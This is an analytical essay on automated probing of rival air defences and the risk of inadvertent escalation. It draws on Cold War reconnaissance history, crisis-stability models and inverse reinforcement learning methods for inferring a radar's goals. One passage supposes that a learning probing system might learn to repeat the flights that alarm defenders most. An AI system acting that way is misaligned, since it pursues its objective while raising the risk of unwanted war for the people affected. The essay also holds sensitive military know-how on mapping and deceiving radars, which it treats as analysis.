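# Automated probing of rival defences and the risk of inadvertent escalation

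## What probing is and what inadvertent escalation means

Military probing means provoking a rival's defences to observe how they respond. Typically, an aircraft flies towards a border until radars switch on and fighters take off, while its crew records which radars and bases respond, and how quickly. States do this in peacetime as well as in war. It carries some danger because the defender may have only minutes to judge whether the aircraft has come to observe or to attack.

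In automated probing, a machine carries out the probes, chooses the next one, or both. For example, an uncrewed aircraft can do the flying, and software can choose where it flies next. The worry is that automated probing could help turn a crisis into a war that neither government wanted, mainly through inadvertent escalation. This occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory, and the conflict worsens as a result. There is no well-documented public case of a learning system running a probing campaign against a state's defences on its own, so part of the argument rests on theory, simulation and comparison with older cases.

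### Probes and their neighbours

A probe provokes a rival's defences and observes how they respond. Passive surveillance observes without provoking, as when an aircraft stays well offshore and records radars that were transmitting anyway. Harassment is provocation meant to tire or humiliate the other side, whether or not anyone records the response. Preparation for attack draws on the same knowledge as probing, but it serves a strike that a government has chosen or wants to have ready, and it includes steps that gather no information, such as moving ammunition forward. A test of political resolve is aimed at a government rather than at its radars, to see how much that government will tolerate.

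These are differences of purpose, which a radar operator cannot see. One flight can measure how quickly the fighters launch, exhaust their crews and show a foreign ministry whether a protest follows. A war planner can also use the recordings years after an intelligence officer collected them for innocent reasons.

An incident near Berlin in 1958 shows how far the purposes can overlap. On 10 November the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that East Germany should take control of the access routes to the city. Four days later Soviet personnel held three US Army trucks on the motorway outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (George and Smoke, 1974) recounts that General Lauris Norstad, the Supreme Allied Commander in Europe, thought the Russians were testing Allied reactions. Norstad proposed sending a test convoy, which would also have been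 a probe, and rescuing it with minimum force if the Soviets stopped it and a protest failed. President Eisenhower instead suspended all convoys to allow time to consult the allies, and when the convoys resumed they passed without incident. Detaining the trucks was harassment by any ordinary standard, but Moscow also learned something from it about how Washington made decisions.

George and Smoke, who studied eleven cases in which the United States failed to deter a rival (dissuade it by threatening consequences), call a political test of this general kind a limited probe. As Levy (2008) explains in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, the challenger creates a controlled crisis, one it can call off, to make the defender clarify an ambiguous commitment. Levy's examples are China's behaviour in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and the Soviet construction of the Berlin Wall in 1961. In a fait accompli,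 by contrast, the challenger believes the commitment is weak and takes what it wants. In controlled pressure, such as the Berlin blockade of 1948, the challenger knows the commitment is firm and tries to wear it down.

Two of George and Smoke's findings carry over to military probing. First, deterrence tended to fail in stages, and each stage gave the defender a warning and the challenger feedback for refining its tactics. A series of probes does the same. Second, in nearly every case the challenger had concluded beforehand that it could calculate and control the risks, and George and Smoke treat that belief as almost necessary for a challenge. They conceded that their evidence for this second finding was thin because the Soviet and Chinese archives were closed to them.

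*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) provides later evidence that supports this, drawing on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military personnel. McClafferty concludes that both sides took greater conventional risks because they thought they could control escalation. Automation could strengthen that belief, since a state can lose a drone without losing a pilot, while weakening actual control by moving choices from people to software.

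### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. The threshold is a matter of judgment, so two governments can disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. Strategists divide escalation into three types according to what the acting side intended and understood.

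In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold and expects to gain by it. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign in the First World War is a standard example. Germany hoped to cripple the British war economy and accepted the risk of bringing in the United States. The United States did enter the war, but the campaign failed to cripple Britain's economy.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with an intentional act, but the side taking it does not realise that it is crossing a threshold. During the 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to hit an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

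Accidental escalation begins with an unintended act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a state commits the escalatory act unintentionally in accidental escalation and unknowingly in inadvertent escalation.

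A probe can lead to any of the three kinds of escalation. If a drone loses its navigation signal and crosses a border, the escalation is accidental. If a commander sends it across to provoke a fight, it is deliberate. If the probe goes exactly as planned but the other side takes it for the opening of an attack, the escalation is inadvertent, and this is the case that matters most here. McClafferty lists intelligence-gathering and cyber intrusions for reconnaissance among the acts that a rival may misread in this way.

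Different types of escalation need different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, and better engineering and procedures can reduce accidents. Neither does much to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the side that causes it sees no danger in its action. That side needs information about its rival's thresholds, which the rival may be reluctant to give because declaring something off limits admits a weakness. Sometimes the information does not exist yet, because leaders do not decide how they would react until the event happens.

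The political scientist Barry Posen developed the idea of inadvertent escalation during the Cold War. James Johnson, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, lists the causes Posen identified: the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure; the fog of war; and offensive military doctrine. Probing involves all three. A state may map its neighbour's radars out of fear, but the neighbour sees only the mapping, not the motive. The maps are also most useful to an air force whose plans begin with destroying radars. Johnson argues that AI increases the danger by speeding up action and reaction, which leaves less time to de-escalate. This is plausible, but the essay supports it with reasoning and scenarios, not actual cases.

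A further objection is that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, although provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*. Horowitz and colleagues likewise know of no accidental war. This record is evidence against the idea that two states slide into war without anyone deciding to fight, but it is weaker evidence against inadvertent escalation, in which the side that reacts usually does decide. In 1950 American leaders did not expect their advance into North Korea to bring China into the war, but China's leaders chose to enter it. Historians still disagree about which line on the map was China's threshold.

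### When fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

A misread probe is most dangerous under crisis instability, when each side would gain by striking first if it thought war likely. Schelling (1980) illustrates this in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* that began as a 1958 paper. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

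A small calculation shows when this fear becomes decisive. Let F be the cost to a state of a war in which it strikes first, S the cost of a war in which its rival does, and p the chance, in that state's own estimate, that the rival will attack if it waits. Count peace as zero. Striking first costs F for certain, while waiting costs S with probability p and otherwise nothing, an average of p × S. Striking first therefore looks better when

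p × S > F, or p > F/S.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the critical risk. If F is 60 and S is 100, the threshold is 60%. If the state then discovers that its forces are more exposed than it had thought, so that S, the loss from being struck first, rises to 300, the threshold falls to 20%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 25% would wait in the first situation and strike in the second, even though its view of the rival's intentions has not changed.

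Probing can change every term. A prober that learns where the radars and missile batteries are can expect to lose less by striking first, so its own F falls. If the probed side realises how much it has revealed, its S rises. The probes may also persuade it that an attack is coming, which raises p. The loss from peace can also rise above zero. If a government is already losing 20 in territory or prestige in a crisis, the threshold becomes (F − 20)/(S − 20), which falls from 60% to 50% with the original figures.

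Ellsberg applied the scheme to a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have added little to retaliation, because a Soviet first strike could destroy them, but a good deal to an American first strike. This would have given the United States more to gain by going first and the Soviet Union more to lose by waiting. The deployment was intended to strengthen deterrence, but it would have lowered both thresholds.

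Schelling found that, between rational players who can see the basic risks, mutual suspicion does not keep building on itself until somebody fires. In his main example, peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also had some fixed probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error. Both sides held back when that probability was 20% for each, and both attacked when it was 80%. The switch came at 50%. If only one side's probability was above 50%, both still attacked, because the other would strike in self-defence and the first would know it. When both were below 50%, thinking about the other's fears did not make either side more likely to attack.

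Schelling's model again produced a gradual build-up once he gave each side an imperfect warning system. A state that fears attack more will accept weaker evidence that one has begun. It then misses fewer real attacks but acts on more false alarms, which gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Schelling compared such a system to the nervousness of the two people with guns. Probes fit this version of the model closely because they produce ambiguous signals that can cause false alarms.

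The arithmetic leaves a good deal out. Ellsberg was modelling all-out nuclear attack, in which the advantages of striking first can be enormous, and a clash over a few radar sites offers nothing comparable. A government also has more choices than striking or waiting. If it finds that a rival has mapped its radars, it can move them, scatter its aircraft or call the rival government. Moving the radars or scattering the aircraft brings S back down.

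### Four degrees of automation

The terms "drone" and "autonomous" are too broad to describe probing usefully, because they don't specify who or what flies the aircraft and decides what to try next.

| Degree | Who flies | Who chooses the next probe | What a response changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | Pilot on board | Crew and commanders | What people decide |
| Remotely piloted | Pilot at a distance, over a data link | Operators and commanders | What people decide |
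| Pre-programmed | Software following a set route or fixed rules | People, before launch | Only what the programmers provided for |
| Learning | Software, or people acting on its advice | Software, within limits that people set | The software's own later choices |

An uncrewed aircraft can belong to any of the last three rows, and observers on the ground can't see most of the difference between them. The learning can also happen away from the aircraft. A program at headquarters could analyse last week's recordings and choose tomorrow's route for an ordinary crewed aircraft. Staff who reprogram a fleet of cheap pre-programmed drones between flights may also learn a lot, even though the drones learn nothing.

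Horowitz and colleagues distinguish older rule-based systems, in which people specify what to do in each situation, from machine learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data. Rule-based software is dependable in the settings its programmers foresaw but often performs poorly elsewhere. Learning software adapts, though sometimes in ways its designers did not intend. A pre-programmed drone probing a rival's defences may therefore accidentally cross a threshold that nobody wrote into its rules, while a learning system might learn to repeat the flights that alarm the defender most because they draw the most informative response. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that badly trained or insecure systems can also lead to inadvertent escalation by feeding false information to decision-makers on the side that relies on them.

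### The chain from probe to war

The claim that automated probing makes unwanted war more likely depends on a sequence of steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Automation changes the probing. With no crew at risk, a state may send more probes or send them closer. Numbers matter even when each flight is fairly safe. If every probe independently has a probability P of setting off a clash, the chance of at least one clash in n probes is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With P at one in a thousand, that is about 10% for a hundred probes and 63% for a thousand. But P may itself be lower for uncrewed aircraft, since shooting one down kills nobody on board.

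2. The probes produce useful knowledge, more of it or sooner than crewed flights would. A defender that keeps its best radars switched off, or varies its replies, can prevent this.

3. That knowledge shifts the incentives to strike first, by making the prober's attack cheaper or leaving the defender more exposed. Knowledge that goes out of date within days may do neither.

4. The probed side notices, and takes the probes for preparation. Routine activity has alarmed a rival before, as a NATO exercise did in the war scare of 1983. Familiarity can also have the opposite effect, when the hundredth flight looks just like the ninety-nine that came to nothing.

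5. The probing touches something the defender cannot afford to lose. The gravest case is entanglement, where the same radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A war could start without this step, but the stakes would be lower.

6. A reply comes before anyone corrects the mistake. Automated defences could shorten the time available. In 1958 Eisenhower was able to stop the convoys and consult the allies, and a defence that answers within seconds leaves no room for that.

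7. Leaders then carry on to war. Most incidents end well before this point, so automation would have to do more than multiply them. It would have to leave governments with less time, worse information or a stronger reason to strike first than they had in the crises that they managed to stop.

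## How a probe makes a defence reveal itself

Probing works because an air defence cannot operate without transmitting signals. A radar finds aircraft by sending out pulses, and a receiver on the aircraft can usually detect a pulse before the radar can detect its echo, because the echo must also travel back. Fighters need directions from the ground, and most missile crews must switch on a guidance radar before they fire.

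### What each step discloses

The prober first chooses a route, a height and a time of day for the flight. If nothing happens as the aircraft approaches, the prober may have found a gap in the radar cover, or the defenders may be watching and choosing not to respond.

Long-range search radars usually detect approaching aircraft. The crew can locate each radar by taking bearings from several points along the route, and recordings of its signals give its frequency and pulse pattern. Much of this information can be collected without provoking the defender. In the 1960s, CIA engineers located the Soviet Union's large "Tall King" warning radars by listening for their signals bouncing off the moon, according to *Engineering in the CIA*, a memoir by Poteat, one of those engineers. A radar's signals do not show whether its operators have noticed an aircraft, so American stations intercepted the tracking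 reports that Soviet radar posts sent to one another in Morse code.

If a probing aircraft keeps coming, the defenders may turn on radars that they normally keep off, including those that guide missiles. In *Quality ELINT* (ELINT is short for electronic intelligence), Nance distinguishes two uses for recordings of radar signals. One is to locate radars and identify their general type, which helped American pilots plan strikes over Vietnam. The other is to measure a radar's signal with the precision that designers of jamming equipment need.

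Next, commanders assign fighters or missiles. The delay between detection and take-off gives the reaction time, and a base that never responds may mark a weak sector. Radio traffic shows how far pilots depend on their controllers. *Lessons from Four North Korean Shootdown Attempts, 1959–81* (Mobley, 2019) reports that US Pacific Command thought North Korean pilots depended on their controllers so heavily that they threatened reconnaissance aircraft only out to 200 nautical miles, well short of their fuel range. The rules for opening fire are the hardest thing to learn safely. If a fighter only shadows an intruder, the prober learns that this intrusion was not enough to draw fire, but it can find out what would be enough only by being attacked.

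A surprise intrusion can expose more of a defence than a planned flight. In March 1964 an American RB-66 with a faulty compass strayed into East Germany during a major Soviet exercise. Peterson's *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a history written for the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that Soviet officers passed frantic orders over open channels although they had voice-scrambling equipment available.

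The aircraft then withdraws or the defenders shoot it down. The point where fighters give up a chase shows how far out they will go. If the aircraft is shot down, the prober still learns from the loss if other stations are listening.

Finally, analysts compare the flight with earlier ones, since a single response may reflect a nervous commander or a broken radar. A declassified U.S. Department of Defense briefing from about 1960 describes a cycle run entirely by people. A centre in the Pentagon received the planned routes each month, reviewed the other side's reactions and recommended changes to later flights.

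How long knowledge from a probe stays accurate depends mostly on how hard it is for the defender to change what the probe revealed. A large fixed radar may stay put for decades, while a missile battery on vehicles can leave within the hour. Signal characteristics stay the same until engineers modify the equipment. Reaction times change with the state of alert, and a single order can change the rules for opening fire. In May 1954 intelligence officers told the crew of an RB-47 bound for the Kola Peninsula that the MiG-15 could not hurt them at 40,000 feet. The fighter that opened fire on them was a newer MiG-17, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*.

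Probing also makes its own results go out of date sooner. According to a declassified report on early American overflights, available in the online archive The Black Vault, the flights hastened the arrival of a new Soviet height-finding radar. Bergin's *The Growth of China's Air Defenses* describes how intrusions by American and Taiwanese aircraft kept Chinese air force leaders focused on air defence.

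### The airship and the ferrets

Germany began hunting for foreign radars from the air in September 1938, when the airship Graf Zeppelin flew along the Czech border. On 30 May 1939 it flew up the North Sea as far as Shetland. British radar followed it there and back, but the Germans found nothing, because their equipment was working badly and they were searching at much shorter wavelengths than the roughly 12 metres the British used. On another flight in August they covered the right band, but an engineer mistook a British radar signal for a German experiment on the upper atmosphere. The Germans had detected British radar but didn't recognise it, because they expected it to resemble their own.

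After the Second World War, the United States sent crewed aircraft full of receivers around the edges of the Soviet Union on what airmen called ferret flights. American intelligence knew very little about Soviet defences in 1945, and Peterson credits the flights with supplying much of the missing information. In the first six months of a European programme in 1957, two aircraft flew 97 missions and recorded 1,535 hours of signals, including some that ground stations could not pick up.

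Most of these flights fell between passive surveillance and probing. Their orders confined them to international waters or friendly territory and forbade provocative flying, according to the Department of Defense briefing. Soviet fighters often responded anyway, and the Americans recorded the response. The results informed war plans. Poteat recalls that measurements of Soviet radar showed far better low-altitude coverage than analysts had assumed, and that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, quickly revised its plans so that bombers would approach at a much lower altitude.

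### Targets with nobody on board

The CIA also found a way to probe without an aircraft. Its Palladium project, which Poteat helped to run, recorded a radar's pulse, delayed it and sent it back. The project team made a false aircraft appear to move across the radar screen by smoothly varying the delay, and made it look larger or smaller by varying the signal's strength. NSA linguists listened for Soviet reports of the false aircraft. The smallest one the Soviets reported indicated how sensitive the radar was and how skilled its operators were.

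During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the team used a destroyer to simulate an American fighter heading for Cuba. A submarine was to release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes, to find the smallest object that the missile radar could detect. Cuban fighters chased the simulated aircraft, and one pilot told his controllers that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire. The Americans then switched off the simulation. The operation put no American pilot at risk, but it simulated an intrusion while both superpowers were on alert for war. The pilot's report was also wrong, since there was no aircraft to see, and a system that learned from such reports would have learned the error.

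Over Vietnam, the US Air Force sent drones to record the radio signal that armed and triggered the warhead of the Soviet-made SA-2 missile. The missile received this signal in the last moments before it exploded, and a receiver had to be close by to pick it up, so no crew could reasonably collect it. The drones were converted target aircraft that flew programmed routes and relayed the signal they recorded.

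The first drone returned untouched because it looked too small on radar to be worth a missile. Missiles destroyed the next two, on 20 October and 6 November 1965, after they had relayed some signals but not the crucial fuzing signal, according to Trench Art's *To Save Crews from Deadly Missiles Over Vietnam*. Engineers and commanders learned from the results between flights. The engineers decided that the electronics were overheating and sent the last drone back to the United States for work. On 13 February 1966 it flew in with a reflector that made it conspicuous on radar, drew a missile and passed the fuzing signal to an EB-66 electronic-warfare aircraft, as The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* recounts.

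Losing a drone also did less political damage than losing a crewed aircraft. In November 1964 China shot down an American drone on a mission meant to activate Chinese air defences and show how they intercepted aircraft. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times* but caused little controversy. Four years earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a crewed U-2 and put its pilot on trial, and the affair wrecked a summit in Paris. The comparison is rough, because there was no summit between Washington and Beijing to disrupt in 1964.

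### The Bekaa Valley, 1982

Israel used the same kind of knowledge for an attack in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Syria had moved surface-to-air missiles there in 1981, and over the following months Israeli drones and other aircraft located the batteries and recorded their radar signals. Many of the launchers were mobile, but the Syrians left them in place for long periods, so the information stayed accurate.

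On 9 June 1982, three days after invading Lebanon, Israel sent decoys that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. Syrian crews switched on their guidance radars and fired. That exposed the radars to missiles that home in on their transmissions and left launchers empty when the strike aircraft arrived. By most accounts, Israel destroyed the majority of about nineteen batteries that afternoon. Syrian fighters went up to intervene and suffered heavy losses over the next few days. People planned and directed the operation, and the drones and decoys had no known ability to learn.

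Israel's use of decoys against Syrian air defences supports the claim that probing can make a first strike easier. A Syrian operator who saw the decoys could not know whether they had come to collect signals, as earlier drones had, or whether bombers were minutes behind. But Israel and Syria were already fighting in Lebanon, so the decoys did not start a war.

### How often flights ended in violence

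Counts of the losses differ, largely because they cover different things. Peterson lists 13 American reconnaissance aircraft that Soviet forces shot down between 1950 and 1964, among more than 30 documented Soviet attacks on American aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Dedication and Sacrifice* counts more than 40 reconnaissance aircraft lost to hostile fire in Europe and the Pacific from 1945 to 1977. A 1992 tally in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives 26 aircraft shot down or forced to land between 1950 and 1966, with 108 airmen killed and others missing. A 1993 press investigation, summarised in Deseret News' *Spy Flights Tested Defenses of Soviets During Cold War*, found that 252 airmen were shot down between 1950 and 1970, and listed 24 as known dead, 90 as survivors and 138 as unaccounted for.

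A rate also needs the number of flights, which is harder to find. The table divides the available counts by one another.

| Flights | Number flown | Shootdowns | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950s | Up to 1,000 (Deseret News) | 10 (Peterson) | 1 in 100 |
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Nearly 3,000 (Deseret News) | 3 (Peterson) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Soviet bloc borders, 1960 | At least 1,380, if the visible monthly total of 115 held all year (Department of Defense) | 1, leaving out the U-2 | 1 in 1,400 or lower |
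| North Korea's east coast, January 1968 to April 1969 | 976 (Mobley) | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The Soviet figures don't support a reliable loss rate. At 115 flights a month, the units in the Department of Defense briefing would have taken only about nine months to fly the press report's total for the 1950s. Censors also removed other units from the briefing. The press total may cover only flights inside Soviet airspace, whereas most of Peterson's losses happened near the borders. The Cold War Museum cites a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper for a loss rate of 1% of sorties, but only at second hand.

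North Korea offers the best basis for estimating the shootdown rate, but the 976 missions counted there came within 60 nautical miles of the coast, while the Navy EC-121 shot down in April 1969 was about 80 miles out. That aircraft belonged to a larger group of flights, so the true rate was probably lower than one in a thousand. A single event is also very weak evidence. If chance alone governed the losses, one shootdown in 976 flights would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 175 to 1 in 39,000.

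Dangerous encounters came in clusters, so chance alone does not explain them. North Korean fighters reacted to 6 of 35 missions (17%) in the first three months of 1967, and to 5 of 172 (3%) in the rest of the year. When they attacked an RB-47 in April 1965, they had taken off in response to reconnaissance aircraft five times in nine days. A formula that gives every flight the same independent risk will therefore understate the danger in a tense month and overstate it in a quiet one.

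American practice also changed the risk. By mid-1963 the United States had a worldwide system for warning reconnaissance crews, and Peterson found no record after that of Soviet weapons killing an American on such a flight near the Soviet Union or its European allies. After the 1965 attack, American crews flew over the Sea of Japan only at night for two years.

### Why the EC-121 did not start a war

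The loss of the EC-121 is the hardest test of the idea that reconnaissance incidents stay contained. On 28 March 1969 North Korea moved two MiG-21s to a training base near the aircraft's usual route. American analysts concluded that the move was for training. On 15 April one of the fighters shot the aircraft down in international airspace and killed all 31 people on board. The EC-121's squadron had flown the route for two years, so the North Koreans and the Americans could study each other's habits.

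President Nixon's advisers considered options ranging from escorted flights to air strikes and even nuclear weapons. Nixon chose to send a large naval force and resume reconnaissance, partly because Washington had struggled to establish where its forces were and what they could do. By the time it knew, it was too late for a quick reprisal. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, called the response weak and disorganised, but the delay gave the government time to choose restraint.

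The attack didn't suggest that an invasion was coming. The fighters left after destroying one slow aircraft, so neither government had much reason to fear that waiting would expose it to a larger attack. North Korea's foreign minister told the Soviet ambassador that tolerating one intruder would bring two the next day, then four or five, and that a firm rebuff made war less likely. But he had an interest in reassuring an ally. CIA analysts thought Kim Il Sung wanted to show the new American president that North Korea's campaign against the South would continue. Either motive was compatible with avoiding a full-scale war.

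In some of the Soviet cases, official cover stories about weather or mapping flights reduced public pressure to retaliate. Peterson mentions a bolder theory, that the flights helped prevent war by giving the superpowers an outlet for limited violence. The absence of war is consistent with that theory, but it is equally consistent with neither government wanting a war.

In August 1981, North Korea fired two missiles at an American SR-71. The United States flew the same route again in October, with other aircraft ready to attack the missile site within 60 seconds of another launch, according to Mobley. North Korea did not fire. If it had, the United States would not have deliberated at length as it did in 1969, because it had decided before the flight to strike back.

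### How defenders hide

The simplest response to a probe is to keep most radars off. A defender can watch with a few search radars, send their tracks to missile batteries by cable and turn on the guidance radars only at the last moment. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian missile crews transmitted in short bursts and moved often. Many of their mobile launchers survived, partly because the crews gave up chances to fire, and they shot down only two crewed NATO aircraft.

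The timing of a radar's silence can reveal what its operators know. Poteat describes a huge Soviet radar called Hen House that tracked American satellites from their first orbit. When a launch in California was on hold, the radar shut down, and it came back on the instant the rocket lifted off. The Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had spies reporting on the launches.

Armed forces also keep some radar signals for wartime. They build extra frequencies and pulse patterns into a radar but avoid using them where a rival might be listening, so jammers designed from peacetime recordings may not work in a war. However, keeping these signals secret limits how much operators can practise with them, and a signal loses much of its value once the enemy has recorded it in combat.

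The third method is deception. A defender can set up dummy transmitters, or it can send fighters from a more distant base or delay them on purpose so that the prober learns a false reaction time. This can backfire politically, because a rival that wrongly believes the defence is weak may be more willing to attack. North Korea's foreign minister said he wanted to avoid that danger by shooting.

### Iran's missile attacks in June 2025

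During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired several hundred ballistic missiles at Israel. According to press reports, Iranian commanders adjusted the attacks by trial and error, changing the timing and size of the salvoes, spreading them over more targets, launching from deeper inside Iran and using more advanced missiles. A larger share of the missiles got through later in the war. These were attacks rather than probes, but the commanders also learned about the defence from each salvo and used the results to plan the next one.

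It is uncertain how much the learning contributed. Better missiles would have raised the success rate even if the commanders had learned nothing, and Israel may have been saving its interceptors as stocks ran down. Israel's military censor restricted reports of where missiles had landed, because an accurate account of the damage would have helped Iran correct its aim.

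## How a learning system chooses probes and models the defender

A learning system that probes a defence must infer the defender's goals from past responses, so that it can predict the next response, and must choose the next probe. During the Cold War, analysts and engineers did both tasks between flights. Researchers have since published methods for automating both, but their reported tests used simulated radars and radio links, not real defences.

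### Treating a radar as a shopper

The most developed method applies to adaptive radars, which change their signal or redirect their beam according to what they have just observed. Engineers call these cognitive radars, a concept that *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) traces to Simon Haykin's work in the early 2000s. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) asked whether a drone could discover such a radar's goal by manoeuvring and recording how the radar adjusted. Inferring a goal from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. The US Air Force's research office funded the study.

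The method comes from economics, where economists test whether a shopper's purchases fit a consistent set of preferences by observing what the shopper buys as prices change. Here the drone's manoeuvres correspond to prices and the radar's settings correspond to purchases. Each probe k is a list of numbers αₖ, and each response is a list βₖ. When the radar is tracking several drones, βₖ(i) is the share of time its beam spends on drone i, and αₖ(i) measures how precisely the radar can already predict that drone's movement. A drone that swerves unpredictably has a low αₖ(i), which acts as a low price and favours spending more beam time on that drone. With only one drone, αₖ describes how strongly it manoeuvres in each component of its motion, and βₖ describes how accurately the radar measures each component.

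The radar also has a budget, which the analyst can set at 1 without changing the result. With two drones, the budget requires that

α·β = α(1)β(1) + α(2)β(2) ≤ 1.

The analyst then asks whether the radar could be choosing each response to maximise some goal U(β), where U rises whenever any part of β rises. The prober does not know U in advance.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, answers that question. If the radar chose response A when it could have afforded response B, then A must rank at least as high as B. If B would have left some of the budget unspent, A must rank strictly higher. The record fits some goal if and only if these rankings never form a contradictory circle. In symbols, the record passes when every probe k can have a number φₖ and a positive number λₖ such that, for every pair of probes k and s,

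φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ).

Here φₖ is the value to the radar of response k, and λₖ is roughly the extra value a slightly larger budget would have brought. A computer can check the inequalities quickly.

Suppose that a drone operator sends the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1) to two different radars.

| | Response to (1, 2) | Response to (2, 1) | Cost of each response under the other probe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
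| Radar A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 2 | Passes |
| Radar B | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | Fails |

All four responses use the whole budget of 1. Radar A always spends its time on the drone that uses less of the budget per unit of time. Each of its responses would exceed the budget under the other probe, so its choices cannot conflict. Radar B's choices do conflict. Under the first probe, it chose (0, 0.5) when (0.5, 0) would have used only half its budget, so it must rank (0, 0.5) higher. Under the second probe it made the opposite choice, which implies the opposite ranking. The two inequalities for Radar B add up to 0 ≤ −0.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

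When a record passes, the theorem also supplies a goal that fits it:

U(β) = the smallest, over all k, of φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ).

For Radar A, setting each φ to 0 and each λ to 1 works, but so would a simpler goal, the total time β(1) + β(2). The prober therefore recovers a set of possible goals. It predicts the next response by ruling out any that would make the whole record inconsistent. If the next probe is (1, 3), every response within Radar A's budget was already within it under (1, 2), so the only consistent response is (1, 0) again. If the next probe is (1, 1), every way of dividing the budget is consistent, so the method cannot usefully narrow down the response.

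Passing the test on two probes is also weak evidence, because a radar that picked a point at random along each budget line would pass eight times in nine. More probes make the test stricter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent 50 random probes to simulated radars with several different goals, and the radars passed, while a radar responding at random failed with high probability.

Real radars may be harder to model. A radar that switches between searching and tracking could fail the test even if it does each job perfectly. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* proposes inferring several goals at once. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which a moving target updates its estimate of a radar's goal while the radar is chasing it.

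### Noise and the choice of the next probe

A drone cannot measure a radar's settings perfectly, and a small measurement error can make a consistent radar appear to contradict itself. The software therefore looks for the smallest allowance T that makes the inequalities hold:

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ [αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ) + T].

The software then simulates the measurement noise many times to see how large a distortion noise alone would cause. If noise would rarely produce a distortion as large as T, say in less than 5% of runs, the software concludes that the radar is not maximising a consistent goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves that this limits the chance of reaching that conclusion about a radar that does have a consistent goal. The guarantee assumes that the prober knows the statistics of its own measurement errors.

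The opposite mistake is to conclude that a radar has a consistent goal when it has none. In simulations with three drones and 20 probes, this mistake became more common as the noise increased, but better probes could reduce it. To find better probes, the software changes every number in the sequence slightly, up or down at random, and estimates the error rate. It then tries the opposite changes and moves towards whichever version did better. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran 200 rounds of this, estimating each error rate from 100 trials. If each trial needed fresh flights, that would take 40,000 sequences of 20 probes, or 800,000 probes. A real campaign would have to do most of this in simulation and would depend on the simulated radar being realistic.

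The procedure minimises only the error of the test. The formula has no term for how a commander on the ground might interpret the manoeuvres.

Some quantities are particularly slow to learn. In *Adversarial Radar Inference*, Krishnamurthy (2020) considers how a drone could estimate the radar's estimate of the drone's position. In one simplified model, in which two estimators feed each other, the variance of the error falls in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of observations, compared with 1/n for ordinary tracking. Cutting the variance to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many observations, rather than ten times.

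### How a radar can hide its goal

The early work assumed that the radar responded honestly. Krishnamurthy and colleagues noted that a radar aware of the probing might deliberately respond badly to confuse the prober, but they left that case aside. *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021) examines it. Lockheed Martin and the US Army Research Office funded the work.

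Their radar calculates its best responses, then alters them just enough that its true goal barely passes Afriat's test. This puts the goal at the edge of the set the prober considers possible, where the prober has least reason to pick it. Radar A could do this by answering the two probes with (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4). Each response would come to 1.1 under the other probe instead of 2, so the record would come close to failing the test. If the radar's real goal is total tracking time, it would give up 30% of that time.

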